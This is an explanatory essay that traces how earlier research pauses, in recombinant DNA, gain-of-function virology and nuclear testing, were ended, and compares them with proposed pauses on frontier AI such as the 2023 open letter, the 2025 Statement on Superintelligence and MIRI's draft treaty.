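Biologists have twice paused risky experiments and later resumed them. In 1974 they put off some of the first gene-splicing experiments, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding work that could make certain viruses more dangerous. Both kinds of work resumed after officials wrote rules that sorted experiments by risk and let most of them go ahead with precautions. Nobody had shown by then that either kind was safe. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous pathogen research, also to last until new rules were ready. It was still in force in late November 2026.

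### The letter of July 1974

In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to splice DNA from one organism into DNA from another. They could then put this recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which copied it every time it divided. The bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria got out and colonised people. Berg put the experiment off.

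In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution in experiments with other animal DNA.

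The letter set no end date. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had good ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, so it could end with the hazards still largely unknown. Nobody had the job of certifying that either condition was met. The signatories did ask the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

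Scientists seem to have complied with the voluntary pause, probably in part because few laboratories could do the work yet and several of their leaders had signed the letter.

### Asilomar

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They disagreed about how much caution was reasonable. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to end the pause without imposing special rules. Others thought the hazards were too uncertain for that.

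Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, helped to bring them together by promoting the idea of breeding bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. This met the second half of the letter's condition, because it gave scientists a way to make spread less likely before they could measure the danger. Lawyers at the meeting also warned the scientists that they might have to pay damages if something went wrong, which may have made strict rules more attractive.

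On the last morning, nearly everyone approved a statement that most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. A few experiments would have to wait, including those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

For most experiments, the pause lasted seven months. The Asilomar statement provided provisional rules for the next sixteen months. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference closed. Dozens of biologists complained that its July 1975 draft was weaker than what they had agreed at Asilomar, and the committee tightened it. The NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the guidelines that June.

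### Matching precautions to risk

The guidelines combined two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, through P3, where low air pressure made air flow inwards, to P4, a sealed laboratory with airlocks, filtered air and showers at the exit. Biological containment began with EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, a weakened strain, laboratory tests had to show that no more than one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory with the foreign DNA. An EK3 strain had also passed tests in animals.

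The table shows how the guidelines treated some common experiments in which researchers cut up an organism's whole DNA and put the pieces into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| The most dangerous pathogens | Forbidden |

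Primate DNA ranked as more hazardous than DNA from other mammals because viruses hidden in it seemed more likely to infect people. Researchers who used a safer bacterium could work in a less secure building, so laboratories had a reason to develop one. Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama spent more than a year breeding the first EK2 strain, which NIH certified in December 1976.

The rankings were mostly informed guesses, and NIH started to relax them within three years. In June 1977 infectious-disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. They concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic germ by accident. K-12 had been in laboratories since the 1920s and survived poorly in the gut. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then tested the hazard in a P4 laboratory.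 They put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. In nearly all the tests the mice stayed free of infection, although the virus itself infects mice very easily.

The first major revision, which took effect in January 1979, exempted some experiments and lowered the containment level for many others. From 1980 most work with E. coli K-12 needed only a P1 laboratory, and by 1982 NIH had replaced its outright prohibitions with case-by-case review. The historian Susan Wright has argued that competition between laboratories and commercial interest did more to loosen the rules than new evidence did. The timing partly supports her argument, since NIH was already preparing to relax the rules before Rowe and Martin published their results. But later experience has supported the decision to relax them, as nobody has traced an epidemic to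 this kind of work.

The guidelines are still in force half a century after the pause ended, but NIH plans to replace them. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover all biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research.

### Who was in the room

Critics objected from the start that scientists were judging their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they were making public policy in private. The organisers of Asilomar had also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Berg later defended this by saying that four days were barely enough to discuss safety.

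That defence is reasonable for ethics, because people still disagree about altering human genes and a pause that waited for agreement might never have ended. It is weaker for weapons. Defectors later revealed that in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was building a large secret weapons programme that used the same techniques to make germs harder to treat. A discussion in California would not have stopped it, but the guidelines were designed to prevent accidents and did nothing about people who wanted to cause harm.

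In July 1976, two weeks after the NIH guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 experiments for three months, mainly because Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. The council appointed a panel of residents, including a nurse, an engineer and a fuel-oil dealer, to decide whether the experiments were safe enough, and extended the halt while the panel worked. The panel recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. The panel's members had no stake in the research, yet they reached almost the same conclusion as the scientists, which is some evidence that self-interest did not distort the guidelines much.

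Critics also wanted Congress to take over regulation of the research. Legislators introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, scientists lobbied against the strictest, and none passed. NIH added members from fields such as law and public health to its committee, but the agency continued to both fund the research and write the rules for it.

### The 2014 funding pause

In gain-of-function research, scientists change a virus or other pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. They do this to test vaccines and drugs and to learn which natural changes to watch for.

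In 2011 two laboratories, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days. They did not resume until January 2013, according to *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell's article about the policies on risky pathogen research that the US government released the following month. The halt lasted about six times as long as planned.

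The next pause came from the US government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and bird flu, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. On 17 October, the White House announced that it would not fund new experiments likely to make influenza viruses or the potentially deadly SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to pause them voluntarily. The pause would last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits and adopted a new policy.

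The pause on dangerous-virus experiments affected 21 NIH projects. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH exempted ten projects, five on flu and five on MERS. The MERS researchers, for instance, needed a strain that would make mice ill so that they could test treatments. The other 11 projects stayed paused, so most of the people with the most urgent reasons to resume had been able to do so before the pause ended.

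Scientists' estimates of the risk differed enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on such flu strains in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll and got 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam work, replied that with his laboratory's precautions, an accident that spread to other people would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

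NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, which produced a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages. The consultants found too little data on human error in laboratories to say how likely a pandemic was. They mostly estimated how much worse an accident with a modified virus would be than one with the natural strain, and found that only a small share of experiments would add much danger. The assessment therefore could not settle the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier, but it did help officials decide which experiments needed extra review. Some proposals for AI pauses would also make a risk assessment a condition of resuming.

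In May 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, advised the government to add oversight only for the small group of experiments that might produce a pandemic virus. The White House turned this advice into guidance for agencies in January 2017, and on 19 December the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, adopted its own version. NIH lifted the funding pause the same day, a little over three years after it began.

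### A review panel with little to review

The 2017 framework required a panel in the department to review certain experiments before NIH could fund them. It covered experiments reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. To have that potential, a pathogen had to be likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill. Work to develop vaccines or monitor natural viruses did not count as enhancement. In 2018 the panel approved flu projects from the two laboratories whose ferret experiments had started the controversy.

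Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, members of a scientists' group at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought the new principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak. Britschgi (2025) writes in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel only ever reviewed "a handful" of experiments and let nearly all of them proceed unchanged.

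The low number does not prove that the system failed, because the advisory board had expected few experiments to qualify and researchers may have avoided proposing any that would. But NIH decided which projects to send to the panel, so the panel could not find out what it was missing. Britschgi also reports that NIH funded gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan, China, during the pause, and that the panel never reviewed it afterwards. NIH officials have denied that the restrictions covered these experiments. Outsiders could not easily check, because the panel's members were anonymous and it published little about its decisions.

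The advisory board was drafting changes to the 2017 policy in early 2020 when Covid-19 interrupted its work. When the board resumed, critics wanted the policy to cover more viruses, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times. The 2017 definition covered only highly virulent viruses, but Covid-19 had shown that a virus could cause a disaster even if it killed only a small fraction of the people it infected. The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later.

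### The pause that began in 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was complete. It gave the White House science office 120 days, until 2 September, to write one.

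The order covered any infectious agent or toxin, while the 2014 pause had covered three kinds of virus. It counted research as dangerous if it could have significant consequences for society and had any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ resist treatment or infect new species. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), NIH stopped taking applications for such work within two days. In June, NIH began suspending existing projects.

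The suspensions were widely unpopular. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. An NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis research probably fell under the order's wording because it often uses drug-resistant bacteria to find out how drugs fail. In July, ASM (2025), the main US society of microbiologists, protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would make it harder to develop tests and treatments.

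Yet Britschgi reports that the list contained almost no virus research, the work most supporters of the order had wanted to stop. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of such work, accused NIH's virology staff of leaving out even the most obvious projects. He had no direct proof of their motives, but the list suggests that a broad definition can stop the wrong work when the funder's own staff apply it.

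The September deadline passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH before it let him go in August, told Britschgi there was no practical reason for the delay. He said the arguments were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds.

The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) divides the suspended work into two categories. The government will no longer fund dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could seriously harm society and that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes. It may fund "potential" gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of those outcomes, after an independent body has reviewed it. Researchers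 must plan this work so that it does not become the prohibited kind, and must stop at once if it does.

Several of the new rules address complaints about the 2017 panel. The review body must name its members and publish an annual report. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that their work is not risky, so it does not have to rely entirely on the cases that funding agencies send it. But it only makes recommendations. The funding agencies set it up, and they still decide what to fund.

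The two categories are hard to separate because someone has to decide when a possible outcome becomes a substantial risk. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said that agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, that the country should invest in safer laboratories instead of prohibiting useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

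The new policy did not end the pause. The 2025 order had set the suspension to last "at least until" a policy was completed, and the policy extends it until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the suspension "will be lifted" once both are in place.

The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October. One part of the policy allows 120 days for guidance, until 17 November, but another allows 180, until 16 January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes for its researchers, still described the work as paused and listed no NIH guidance on it. The list might be incomplete, but it included other NIH notices from earlier that month.

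### Replacing a pause with rules

The people who called for pauses in 1974 and 2014 also assigned someone to write the rules that would follow. This gave scientists who wanted to resume their work something specific to push for. Some were very eager. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results. During the 2014 pause, researchers pressed for exemptions, and half the projects got one.

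Sorting the work into categories also made agreement easier. Someone who feared experiments with tumour viruses in 1976 could still accept experiments with harmless bacteria. If the only choice had been to allow everything or nothing, the most worrying experiments would probably have delayed all the others.

The whaling commission also had people drafting rules, whalers impatient to resume, and a formula that applied to each whale stock separately, but its new rules needed a three-quarters vote and never got one. The NIH director could issue the 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines without such a vote, and in 2017 a single department adopted the framework that let funding for dangerous-virus experiments resume. In Switzerland, Parliament deleted the rules that would have let GM crops grow beside conventional ones.

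This made it easier to end the pauses, but it left much of the power with NIH, which wanted the research to continue and paid for most of the experiments it regulated. The 1976 guidelines were still strict, perhaps because so many people were watching. The 2017 framework was looser in practice, and it drew criticism similar to what nuclear opponents said when the NRC wrote the rules that ended its own licensing freeze.

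The 2025 pause also has assigned rule-writers, impatient researchers and a plan for restoring permission by category, but it has lasted more than a year past its first deadline. One difference is that the White House wants some of this research to stop permanently, so finishing the rules would not allow all of it to resume. The other is that the suspension continues when officials are late, which holds up researchers who cannot write the missing guidance themselves.

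## Pauses between rivals: the nuclear test moratoria of 1958 and 1992

A pause between military rivals can end as soon as one of them resumes, because the other then has little reason to wait. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed less than three years later. The United States stopped again in 1992. By October 2026 it had not set off another nuclear explosion, although President Trump had called for a return to testing a year earlier.

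### A halt without a treaty

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. People around the world feared the radioactive fallout, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. President Eisenhower worried about his country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in May 1954. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how this concern led to a pause and then a treaty.

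In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests, which put pressure on the other nuclear powers to follow. That summer, Soviet and Western scientists met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide whether a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

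The day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all fitted in more tests before the talks opened on 31 October. The Soviet Union carried on for several days afterwards before it stopped too. Eisenhower complained about these tests in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). Nobody had signed anything, so each government had only made its own promise to stop and could take it back.

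In 1959 the United States and Britain extended their promises not to test nuclear weapons, with the new term ending on 31 December. The Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did. As *Time* noted, this left the Americans to choose between continuing the pause and taking the blame for ending it.

On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire in two days and that the United States would then consider itself "free to resume" testing. He promised to give notice before any test and said that laboratory work on weapons would continue. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) blamed the Soviet experts for the lack of progress. The moratorium expired without renewal, but none of the three countries tested for another twenty months.

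The talks stalled over inspections. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The Soviets at first demanded what amounted to a veto over visits. They later dropped that demand, but by then the Americans had produced new data suggesting that small tests were harder to identify than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data turned out to be wrong. By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty, leaving their leaders to settle the number of inspections and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance of a deal at that month's summit disappeared.

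### Preparing to resume

The American laboratories used the pause to do as much as they could without full tests. At Los Alamos, scientists ran "hydronuclear" experiments, which released little or no nuclear energy. According to Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments*, these revealed safety problems in some existing warheads, but engineers could not make some of the necessary design changes until testing resumed. The Livermore laboratory expanded its computers to simulate explosions and studied tunnels for underground tests. Throughout the pause, the Pentagon pressed for permission to resume testing.

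Soviet preparations are harder to document. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, most American military experts and scientists inferred from the pace of the tests that it must have planned them for at least a year, according to Time's *The Atom*. They drew this conclusion when many Americans felt cheated, but it is plausible. Some also suspected that the Soviets had been testing underground all along, which nobody could check.

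The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been under pressure from his own military to test. In October the Soviet Union set off two explosions that the Americans estimated at 30 and 50 megatons. President Kennedy had resumed underground tests within two weeks of the Soviet resumption, but he waited until April 1962 to test in the atmosphere. Britain joined in reluctantly. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds no strong lobbying for tests from the British military or atomic scientists.

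The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. That is nearly as many as they and Britain exploded in the atmosphere in the six years up to 1958, although the 1961–62 total includes underground tests. Much of the testing that the pause stopped therefore seems to have happened soon afterwards.

A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe studied about the first 50 Soviet tests and concluded that the Soviet Union was catching up in many areas. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that Kennedy now wanted any future ban to include inspections for test preparations as well as tests. Such a ban would have been much harder to agree on, because laboratories can design weapons and plan tests without doing anything an outsider can detect.

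### The 1963 treaty

Kennedy still wanted a complete ban, partly because he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. American officials had first asked for about 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. They later reduced their request to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five, but Khrushchev offered two or three.

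The two sides were close on the number of inspections, five against three, but they also disagreed about how inspections would work. Khrushchev objected to having any foreign inspectors. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspections could therefore be dangerous for the weaker side even if it did not intend to cheat.

The negotiators solved the problem by dropping the part of the ban that needed inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three countries signed on 5 August 1963, prohibits tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but permits them underground. The Americans had suggested this several times since 1959, and Khrushchev had rejected it until the late spring of 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and in June Kennedy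 gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev admired.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground testing, which was more expensive but let the weapons laboratories continue their work. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued testing. The treaty spared people a great deal of fallout, although France and China did not join and went on testing in the atmosphere. It did much less to slow the arms race, because underground tests became routine.

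### A nine-month pause that lasted decades

By the summer of 1992, Russia and France had both stopped testing. In August the US Senate voted 68 to 26 for a pause, with 17 Republicans in favour. President George H. W. Bush had threatened a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. But supporters had attached the pause to a bill that funded the Supercollider, a particle accelerator in his home state of Texas. The Independent reported that he signed the bill reluctantly.

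The law stopped tests for nine months. It then allowed the government to carry out up to 15 tests for the safety and reliability of existing weapons, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*. From 30 September 1996 it barred all further tests "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". A foreign test would therefore lift the ban automatically, which is an unusually strong effect for a review trigger.

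The nine-month pause was due to end in 1993, after which the United States could have tested again. President Clinton extended it more than once, and the government never used any of its 15 permitted tests. The White House kept the option of testing open for a time, and in a statement in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1993) it ordered preparations for possible tests the following year. It said the decision would depend partly on how much tests could improve the safety of the arsenal, whether China and others had joined the pause, and how treaty talks were progressing.

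China had not joined and was still testing. In June 1995 France announced eight more tests, according to a Senate text in the Congressional Record. The United States did not resume testing in response, though in 1961 a rival's resumption had ended the pause within days. Both France and China stopped testing in 1996. In June 1996, Senators Jon Kyl and Harry Reid proposed letting the United States test after the 1996 cut-off (Congressional Record, 1996). The administration objected that this might wreck the treaty talks, and the proposal did not become law.

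The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which was supposed to replace these voluntary pauses, bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in September 1996 but cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia had ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

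The 1992 law no longer does much to prevent testing either. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea later tested six times. Under the law's wording, the first of these tests lifted the American prohibition. Since then, the pause has depended on successive presidents choosing not to test. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes the moratorium as voluntary, and each president up to Biden said he would continue it.

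### Maintaining warheads without explosions

That choice was easier because the United States had found a way to maintain its weapons without test explosions. In 1993 Clinton began the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which uses computer models and laboratory experiments to check that ageing warheads still work. By August 2025 scientists had done 34 "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces report on whether the arsenal is safe and reliable.

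This annual report lets the people who know most about the weapons say whether they need a test. So far it has not led a president to order one. In 2024 the head of the agency that runs the programme said there were "no technical reasons" to test. That official had an interest in saying the programme worked. But the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, also points out that nobody in the US government has made a technical case for testing.

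The programme has also kept the laboratories busy and well funded, which probably reduced their resistance to the ban. For the 2026 fiscal year, the government requested $4.2 billion for the research portion alone. The government has also kept the option of testing, and aims to be able to carry out an underground test within two to three years of a presidential order.

### The 2025 call to resume

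On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Chinese leader Xi Jinping, Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later his energy secretary said the tests would be "non-critical explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025). Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, asked officials to consider whether Russia should prepare for its own tests.

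In February 2026, the administration said that Trump had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests, and accused China of conducting one on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

The CTBT's monitoring network, which operates even though the treaty is not in force, had recorded two tiny tremors twelve seconds apart that day. Robert Floyd, the network's head, said they were too small to identify. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that Norwegian seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. An inspection might have settled the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

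The United States has so far responded by improving detection. In September 2026 the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise muffled nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that the administration wanted the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. On 9 October, Daryl Kimball still described renewed American testing as a threat that had not been carried out, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

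### Why the second pause lasted longer

Monitoring of nuclear tests has improved greatly since 1958. The 170 monitoring posts that scientists had proposed then had not been built, and even if built would have missed one in ten underground explosions of five kilotons. Today's network can detect explosions of about half a kiloton anywhere, and much smaller ones near known test sites.

Monitoring cannot detect every test, but the tests that are easiest to hide are also the least useful. The table draws on the US National Academies' 2012 findings, which Liang and the Hoover Institution summarise.

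| Size of explosion, in TNT | What a country could learn or do |
|---|---|
| A few kilograms | Check the safety of warheads and correct some computer models |
| 1 to 100 tons | Test computer models further and develop low-yield weapons |
| 100 to 1,000 tons | Improve some designs and prove that compact weapons work |
| Several thousand tons, in repeated tests | Develop new types of strategic weapon |

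A country can muffle a nuclear test by exploding the device in a large cavity in hard rock, which can make the explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller than it is. American officials estimate that the 2020 event looked like a ten-ton explosion. If it was a Chinese test muffled to that degree, its true size was between 200 and 400 tons, large enough to be useful to weapon designers. The United States accused China of testing more than five years after the event. DiNanno quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that detecting a violation matters only if the violator then faces consequences.

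The United States also had less to gain from testing in 1992 than either superpower had in 1961. In 1961 the Soviet Union was behind, weapon designs were changing quickly, and a few dozen tests could narrow the gap. By 1992 the Americans had carried out about 1,030 tests and Russia and the Soviet Union 715, while China would stop after 45. A general halt suits the country with the most test data. This helps explain why the Americans could tolerate Chinese and French tests in the mid-1990s, though not why China stopped.

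The Cold War had also ended, so the second pause faced nothing like the Berlin crisis. Two cases are too few to show how much of the difference came from better monitoring and how much from better relations.

### A pause between American and Chinese AI developers

A pause on frontier AI would probably be closer to the 1958 moratorium than to the 1992 one. AI developers still learn a great deal from each new model. A better model is also useful immediately and, unlike a warhead, can help develop its successor. The gains from resuming first could therefore be larger than they were in 1961, although how much larger depends on how quickly the trailing side could catch up.

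Violations of an AI pause would also be harder to detect than violations of a nuclear test ban. A nuclear explosion sends waves through the ground that other countries can record. Large data centres are hard to hide, but from outside it is difficult to tell whether their chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers. Small violations could matter too, because researchers can use small experiments to find methods that also improve large models. Inspectors might be able to check for violations, but they might also learn trade secrets or discover how far behind a country was, which was Khrushchev's objection.

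Both countries could also use a pause in training to prepare for a quick restart, as the Soviet Union seems to have done during the nuclear test moratorium. They could keep building data centres and improving their methods. A ban on such preparation would have to cover much of the ordinary computing industry.

Stockpile stewardship has only a partial equivalent in AI. During a pause, companies could keep selling their existing models and studying how to make them safer, which would protect some of their income and keep their researchers employed. But stewardship works because the United States mainly wants its present warheads to keep working, while AI companies want better models, which they would not get by maintaining old ones.

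The 1963 treaty suggests a more modest agreement, which would ban only what each side can verify, perhaps the largest training runs. Developers would put more effort into whatever was still allowed, just as the superpowers moved their tests underground. That was an acceptable result in 1963, because fallout alarmed the public most and underground tests released far less of it. With AI, much of the danger comes from what the models can do, and it would remain if developers reached the same capabilities by a permitted route.

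## What would end the AI pauses proposed since 2023

People who want to stop or slow frontier AI have written much more about what to restrict than about how the restrictions would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks this is natural for early work, but argues that governments would care about how the restrictions end before they signed anything. Most of the proposals would last either until AI is safe or until a government has written rules for it, and a few are short waits with an end date. Anthropic has adopted some of the proposed measures for itself. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and contains no pause.

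### Until AI is safe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter to AI laboratories. The signatories asked them to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Failing that, they wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. No laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

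The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a pause of at least six months. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to use that time to write protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase Britain's delegation had used about whaling in 1981. The signatories did not say whether laboratories could resume after six months if the protocols were unfinished.

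Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He believes an extra year or two would be very useful now. This also affects how a pause can end, because if researchers can't finish anything useful during it, there is no result to wait for and the pause can end only on a set date.

In October 2025 the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and controllably.

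Lifting the ban would require both scientific consensus and public support, so a scientific finding alone would not be enough. In Switzerland, a finding that GM crops were safe did not end the ban on growing them. A referendum or a series of polls could measure public support for superintelligence. Scientific consensus would be harder to establish. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and the best ways to deal with them, but expects a survey today to produce contradictory answers and no clear majority. The statement gives nobody the job of deciding when there is enough agreement, so the ban would continue until somebody took on that job.

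The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a treaty to put such a ban into practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.

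Those limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because models would otherwise keep improving within the computing limit. People could still use existing models.

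Under the full text of the draft (2025), the treaty "shall be of unlimited duration". Its governing body, the Executive Council, would hold a conference every three years to assess how the treaty was working, but the conference would not have to change anything. Amendments would need the consensus of the council, which would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the limits in place by itself, whereas keeping the whaling moratorium takes more than a quarter of the votes.

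The limits might also rise gradually without an amendment, because a technical body would test new models and could revise the training thresholds, subject to the council's veto. But the drafters see it as a strength that the treaty is hard to loosen, and describe it as "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds". The American committee staff in 1982 likewise thought the whaling decision would be hard to overturn.

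They expect the ban to end eventually, perhaps after decades. Finke quotes conditions they suggest for ending it, including an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. The articles on revision and duration don't include any such conditions or name anyone to certify that they have been met.

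This treaty would also be much harder to leave than the whaling one, which let Japan resume commercial whaling as soon as it had left. Under the MIRI draft, a country could withdraw only if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, and it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. MIRI wants to prevent one country from leaving and others from following it into a race. These terms might do that, but they could also discourage governments from joining. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

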